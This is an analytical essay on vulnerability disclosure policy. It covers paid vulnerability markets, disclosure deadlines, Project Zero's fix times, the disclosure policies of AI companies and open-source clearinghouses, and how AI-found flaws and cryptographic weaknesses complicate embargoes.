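Somebody knows about a flaw the whole time it is being fixed. Early knowledge is valuable because, with a month's notice, a bank can switch off the vulnerable feature or a criminal can use it to rob the bank. Anyone who has this knowledge can share, sell or leak it.

### A company that warns only its subscribers

In the early 2000s, the security company iDefense began paying people for flaws and warning its subscribers about them. Until then, most finders had reported flaws for free to CERT, a publicly funded coordinator that contacted the software's maker, waited for a patch and then warned everybody. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang (2005) asked which arrangement was better for users.

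The model has one flaw, one honest finder, one attacker, and either a company or a public coordinator that receives the report. The finder and the attacker each decide how hard to search. Users differ in how much they would lose in an attack, and they subscribe if they expect to save more than the fee. A company without competitors sets a fee that only a third of users will pay. The rest each have less to lose, but together they account for 30% of the possible harm.

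A company that buys flaws to protect its subscribers gains by leaking each flaw once those subscribers are safe. If attackers learn of every flaw the company buys, users without a subscription are in more danger, so people will pay more to subscribe.

The table applies the paper's formulas to the settings used in its graphs, assuming nobody finds a flaw without effort. Losses are in arbitrary units and include subscription fees.

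| Who receives the report | Chance that the attacker finds the flaw first | Users' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Public coordinator that pays nothing | 42% | 13.9 |
| Company that leaks | 22% | 19.0 |
| Company that does not leak | 37% | 12.9 |
| Public coordinator that pays finders | 25% | 8.4 |

The unpaid coordinator receives no reports in this case, yet users are better off than with the leaking company. The company's rewards halve the attacker's chance of being first, but its leaks and fees harm users more than this helps them. A coordinator that pays finders does best, even after counting the 2.4 units of public money it spends on rewards.

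A company that never leaks helps users only while free reports are rare. With these settings, users do better with the unpaid coordinator once the finder and the attacker each have about a 12% chance of coming across the flaw without trying, because the coordinator would pass such a report to everybody, while the company would charge for it. AI has made free reports common, as the curl project found after it stopped paying for reports, so in this model, users would probably now do better with a public coordinator.

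The result depends on the strong assumptions that the company has no competitors, faces no lawsuits for leaking and loses no customers over it. It also depends on attacks happening immediately and on a warning from the coordinator protecting every user, although in reality many people never install the fix. A real company that leaked would risk its reputation, so the model is better evidence of a conflict of interest than of how such companies behave.

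Data on security alerts suggest that paid markets for vulnerabilities did not make attacks worse. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) found in two years of alerts that these markets delayed exploitation and reduced the number of alerts. It did not find that they made attackers less likely to exploit a flaw at all, though a later analysis did.

### The best deadline for a software maker

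A coordinator also has to decide how long to wait before making a flaw public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets this deadline and a software maker that then decides when to release the patch. The maker bears only part of its users' losses, so it tends to release the patch later than would be best for society. A deadline can correct this because the maker loses more if the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready.

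Suppose attacks cost users an average of $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $100,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. The maker bears a tenth of these losses. Rushing a patch is expensive, so on day *t* the maker saves $450,000/*t* by waiting one more day.

| Deadline | Patch released | Days public without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 450 | 0 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 0 |
| 45 days | Day 45 | 0 |
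| 30 days | Day 45 | 15 |

Without a deadline, the maker waits until day 450 to release a patch, when delaying another day would save it only $1,000, the same amount the delay would lose it. The best day for society is day 45, when the maker's saving from another day's delay has fallen to $10,000, equal to the users' daily losses. A 45-day deadline gets the patch released that day. A 30-day deadline doesn't get it released any sooner, because working faster would cost the maker more than the publicity does, and users lose $1.5 million in the 15 days between disclosure and the patch.

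Arora and colleagues also show that giving the maker longer does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature, the best deadline is shorter. But this can increase the total harm, because other users may need to leave the feature on.

### Whether deadlines speed up patches

Publishing a flaw seems to push software makers to fix it. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that a maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. Their estimate is for actual publication, whereas a disclosure deadline works mainly through the threat of publication.

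The longest record of a threat to publish unfixed flaws comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. It normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. Makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 in 2018, according to Schoen (2022). Only one flaw remained unfixed after the 14-day grace period, though 14% needed it. Of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021, makers fixed 351 and declined to fix 14, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers credit greater transparency and responsible disclosure policies*. Linux was the fastest, averaging 25 days, and Oracle the slowest, averaging 109 days for seven flaws.

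These figures don't show how fast the same makers would have been without a deadline. Schoen suspected that the makers had also learned from one another, and cautioned that they may handle Project Zero's reports faster than most other reports because they trust the team and face the threat of publication.

The record for 2026 is more mixed. By 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 flaws from that year's reports as fixed, half of them within 42 days. Three had taken more than 90 days, and six others were overdue and still unfixed. Five of those six were in Android or Pixel products made by Google, which had set the deadline.

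Some of the wait comes from software makers' release schedules. On 26 October, Apple fixed eight flaws that Project Zero had reported on several days between 25 August and 10 September. A shorter deadline might persuade Apple to release fixes more often, but Apple would then have to do more testing and users would have to install more updates.

The list also has a column for the first known date a user's device had the fix. The entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws.

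### Three disclosure policies

Project Zero, OpenAI and Anthropic now follow quite different rules. OpenAI's terms below come from its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). Anthropic's come from its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which applies to flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027.

| | Project Zero | OpenAI | Anthropic from 2027 |
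|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days | None | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |
| Extension | 14 days | Case by case | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
| Flaw under attack | 7 days | May publish at any time | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| Technical details after a patch | 30 days later if the maker met the deadline | Usually with the maker's consent | Usually 30 days later |

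Project Zero adopted its 30-day wait in 2021 to give users time to install fixes. In July 2025 it began a trial of announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them, naming the maker and the product but giving no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that many of the team's recent findings were in components such as chip drivers. A chip maker may finish a fix long before phone makers put it into their own updates, and phone makers who see an early notice know to ask for the fix.

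Willis argued that the notice would not help attackers, because it is "an alert, not a blueprint". That was a fair judgement in mid-2025, but AI has since made it easier to search a product for flaws once a notice has named it. Attackers probably learn little from a notice about Apple's image software, which many people already examine, but they may learn more from one about a small library that nobody had thought worth searching.

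OpenAI keeps its vulnerability reports private by default and does not commit to a publication date. It may publish without permission if attackers are already using the flaw, if it can't reach the maintainer, or if the maker has not acted with enough care. The lack of a fixed deadline suits a volunteer who needs time, but it puts little pressure on a company that replies but makes slow progress.

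Anthropic's new deadlines replace its 90-day limit. Of the 57 fixes on Project Zero's 2026 list, only 19 arrived within 30 days and 29 within 45. Many software makers would have to work much faster to meet the new deadlines, even with extensions. They have reason to, because others may find the same flaw before they fix it.

### A volunteer project with a 30-day deadline

A company can respond to a shorter deadline by moving staff from other work, but a volunteer with one free evening a week can't. Suppose a volunteer needs 120 days to fix the flaw in the earlier example, whatever the deadline. With a 90-day deadline, the flaw is public and unpatched for 30 days, which costs users $3 million. With a 30-day deadline, it is public and unpatched for 90 days, which costs them $9 million.

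Some small projects fix flaws quickly. The maintainers of FreeType, an open-source library for displaying fonts, fixed four of the flaws Project Zero reported in 2026, each within four days. The Linux kernel's developers fixed five in 7 to 31 days. But a few reports from a trusted team are much easier to handle than the 45 that Anthropic sent curl in one batch.

Publication can also help a project whose maintainer is absent. The manufacturers that used FatFs could write their own patches only once they knew about the flaws. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic plans to bring in an outside coordinator and then publish when the normal deadline expires. That gives someone else a chance to write a fix first, although 30 days is not long to find that person.

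Anthropic also says it will agree on a manageable pace with a small project before sending it many findings, and will include a suggested patch where it can. It generally accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gets 15 more days. This could tempt overworked maintainers to understate the danger.

The deadlines and the promised pace are hard to combine. From May to November 2026, Anthropic's reports exceeded known fixes by about 18 a day. If that continued and Anthropic kept strictly to its deadlines, it would soon publish about 18 unpatched flaws a day. By November it probably had some 2,500 reports more than 90 days old with no known patch. Maintainers have little reason to fear a deadline if enforcing it would do that much damage.

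Anthropic could reduce maintainers' workload by sending fewer reports, but that wouldn't shorten the time that users are exposed. The unreported flaws would wait at Anthropic, where no deadline applies, and attackers could find them in the meantime.

A better rule might depend on who has to fix the flaw. A finder could give 30 days to a company that sells the product, and give a volunteer project longer unless somebody is paying for help with the fix. Deciding which projects are commercial would sometimes be difficult, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires authorities to make that decision.

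### Clearinghouses for reports

A clearinghouse collects reports from many finders and passes them on, so that a maintainer doesn't have to read about the same flaw repeatedly. Three groups now do at least part of this work for open-source software.

| | Distros list | Akrites | Athena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | The open-source security community | Linux Foundation | Chainguard, which sells secured open-source packages |
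| Main work | Giving Linux distributors finished fixes early | Checking reports, removing duplicates, preparing patches and coordinating publication | Preparing fixes and other protection for members |
| Who hears before the public | Linux distributors | The response team and the maintainers it contacts | Members, according to their role |

The distros list, the oldest of the three, is a private mailing list. A project that has finished a fix can send it there so that distributors such as Debian can prepare their packages before the public announcement. The list has traditionally allowed flaws to be kept secret for at most 14 days. It doesn't verify reports or write patches.

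Akrites, launched in June 2026, starts much earlier. Its founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Citi and JPMorganChase, have promised engineers and money. Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation's security fund, is providing the initial funding, but the Linux Foundation (2026) did not say how much. Akrites runs a shared response team that will take over important packages with no active maintainer, as "maintainer of last resort". FatFs might benefit if Akrites considers it important enough and decides that a maintainer who doesn't reply is inactive.

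JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, wants Akrites to measure its success by how many systems have installed a patch rather than how many patches it has published. That would be a better measure than most of the figures companies released in 2026. In August, Akrites was still working out how to fit in with distributors and existing projects.

Athena offers its members protection before the public hears of a flaw. Its members include Cloudflare, Cisco, BNY, Morgan Stanley and JPMorganChase. They send in findings, and Athena removes duplicates and builds fixes in secret. Security companies in the group also get a private feed of unpublished flaws, which they use to block attacks on their customers' networks. Athena then passes each finding to Akrites, which works with the maintainer on a permanent fix.

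Chainguard (2026) reported that Athena had processed more than 40,000 findings three weeks after its launch, and that 42% of them were of high or critical severity. Chainguard did not say how many had led to a fix that a maintainer accepted. If most of the findings are duplicates or mistakes, processing them may save maintainers a lot of reading, but the total doesn't show whether users are safer.

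Athena resembles the company Kannan and Telang describe that doesn't leak information. Its members are safer, and other users are worse off only if attackers learn something from the early protection. Attackers could do so by obtaining a secured package that a member installs, which contains the fix, and comparing it with the ordinary version. Chainguard also sells such packages, so it gains customers when people worry about unpublished flaws. It still has a reason to give findings to Akrites, because once there is a permanent fix, it won't have to keep maintaining its own version.

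Accidental leaks become more likely as more organisations know about a flaw. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 40% with 50. Adding a recipient is worthwhile if it protects enough users to outweigh the added risk. A company that runs a large part of the internet's traffic may easily protect that many, while a consultancy that only wants to advise its clients may not.

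### Objections from open-source developers

Some developers were wary of Akrites. On oss-security, a public mailing list, Albert Veli worried that it would duplicate the distros list and split the community between two parallel processes. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that the distros list takes part only in the last stage, after a project has checked and fixed a flaw. According to *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Perron, 2026), Akrites' director agreed and said Akrites would use existing procedures for publication. Akrites plans to check each finding and prepare a patch before contacting a project, though some projects may need a different approach.

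Another message on the list claimed that Akrites would publish its own fixed version if a project did not repair its software "fast enough". Wheeler, who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, pointed out that under the announcement, Akrites can do this only if nobody actively maintains the package. Akrites will still have to decide who counts as active, and a volunteer who has asked for fewer reports might look inactive to a bank that wants a patch within a week.

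Maintainers may also have little choice about taking part. If the largest AI companies send all their findings through Akrites, a project that dislikes the Akrites process will still receive its reports. The arrangement is most useful to maintainers if they can set the pace and turn down patches. The Linux Foundation promises that fixes will go to projects "on maintainers' terms".

### What Glasswing partners could tell others

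Companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing originally had to keep what they found inside the programme. According to Quartz, partners had asked for this because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers knew they were taking part. Both concerns are reasonable for a bank with unfixed flaws in its own systems, but weaker when the flaw is in a library that thousands of other organisations use.

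In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms of Project Glasswing to let partners say that they belong to the programme and share findings, tools and code with anyone they choose, provided they follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists other companies' security teams, regulators, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, the press and the public among the permitted recipients.

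US Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. He also encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to allow such warnings. Some American banks were already passing findings to smaller banks that had no access to the model.

The change allows partners to share findings but doesn't require them to. A partner that finds a flaw in a shared library has a good reason to tell the maintainer, because the partner needs the fix too. It has less reason to warn a competitor about a configuration mistake they both made. The Next Web also notes critics' complaint that 40 to 50 organisations still see the findings before anyone else. Letting partners tell others makes this advantage less harmful, but the partners still choose whom to tell.

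### When a code change gives the flaw away

An embargo protects users only while attackers can't discover the flaw themselves. Open-source developers usually make changes in public, and a fix may appear in the project's main code days or months before it reaches a version that people install. Few attackers had time to search thousands of changes for the one that repaired a serious flaw, but an AI model can read all of them.

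Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). He says this makes embargoes less effective, so projects need to patch and release faster.

The earlier race formula gives the chance that attackers have a working attack before the project releases the fixed version. If they need three months on average to build one after the fix appears in the public code, that chance is 28% for a release 30 days later and 2% for a release two days later. If AI cuts their average time to a week, the chances rise to 99% and 25%. Even two days is then uncomfortably long, and users still have to install the update afterwards.

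Some fixes never reach a released version. Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca searched popular open-source projects for flaws that developers had repaired in the main code but not in the latest release. Nisimi says the results are "in the thousands" (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). Most of the developers knew they were fixing a security flaw. Copying the fix into each supported version is a separate job, often done by hand, and small teams tend to concentrate on new features. Some had set up automation for the copying but never used it.

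This kind of flaw should be cheap to remove because somebody has already found it and written a fix. A sponsor would only have to pay for adapting, testing and releasing that fix. The same AI search that helps attackers can also give maintainers a list of fixes they forgot to release.

Projects can prevent the problem by preparing a fix privately and publishing the code and the new version on the same day. GitHub and similar sites let maintainers do this work in private. But a private fix gets fewer reviewers and can't be run through all of the project's public tests, so mistakes are more likely. For a minor flaw, working in public may be better, as curl has decided.

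By making it cheap to search for flaws, AI weakens Rescorla's case for leaving some of them unreported. In the model from *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, releasing an update that reveals a flaw can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply.

### Weaknesses that no single maintainer can patch

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses that their AI models had found. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also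 said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The maintainer of a cryptography library can correct a mistake in its code, such as the one in wolfSSL. A weakness in a cryptographic method affects every program that uses the method, even those that use it correctly. Replacing the method requires a new standard, changes to many libraries and updates to devices that may not support the replacement. Both ends of a connection also have to switch. If a bank's server drops the old method before its customers' phones can use the new one, those customers can't connect.

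Retiring a flawed cryptographic method can take decades. In 2005, researchers showed that SHA-1, a widely used method for producing a digital fingerprint of a file, was weaker than its designers intended. Others demonstrated a practical attack in 2017, and the US standards agency plans to finish retiring SHA-1 by the end of 2030. A deadline of 30 or 90 days would make little sense for such a weakness. Under a separate provision of its policy for problems that affect many projects at once, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the necessary information and support before publication.

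It may be impossible to tell every maintainer about a flaw and still keep it secret. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, a secret shared with 1,000 of them would almost certainly get out. Telling only the US government avoids that problem, but the NSA both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes. It could move its own government's systems to a safer method while continuing to exploit the weakness elsewhere. There is no public evidence that it is doing so, but people in other countries have no way to check.

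The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is strong here because two companies already had such findings and models elsewhere are improving. A pause in the United States would not stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same weaknesses, and it might delay work on replacements.

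The companies could share the details with a small international group of cryptographers and standards bodies, and tell everyone else which methods to replace without explaining why. The Ethereum Foundation did something similar when it told Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. A public warning gives users a reason to act, but it also shows attackers where to search with their own AI models. Waiting is risky too, because if any of the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker can record private messages now and read them once the method fails. Replacing the method later won't protect those messages.
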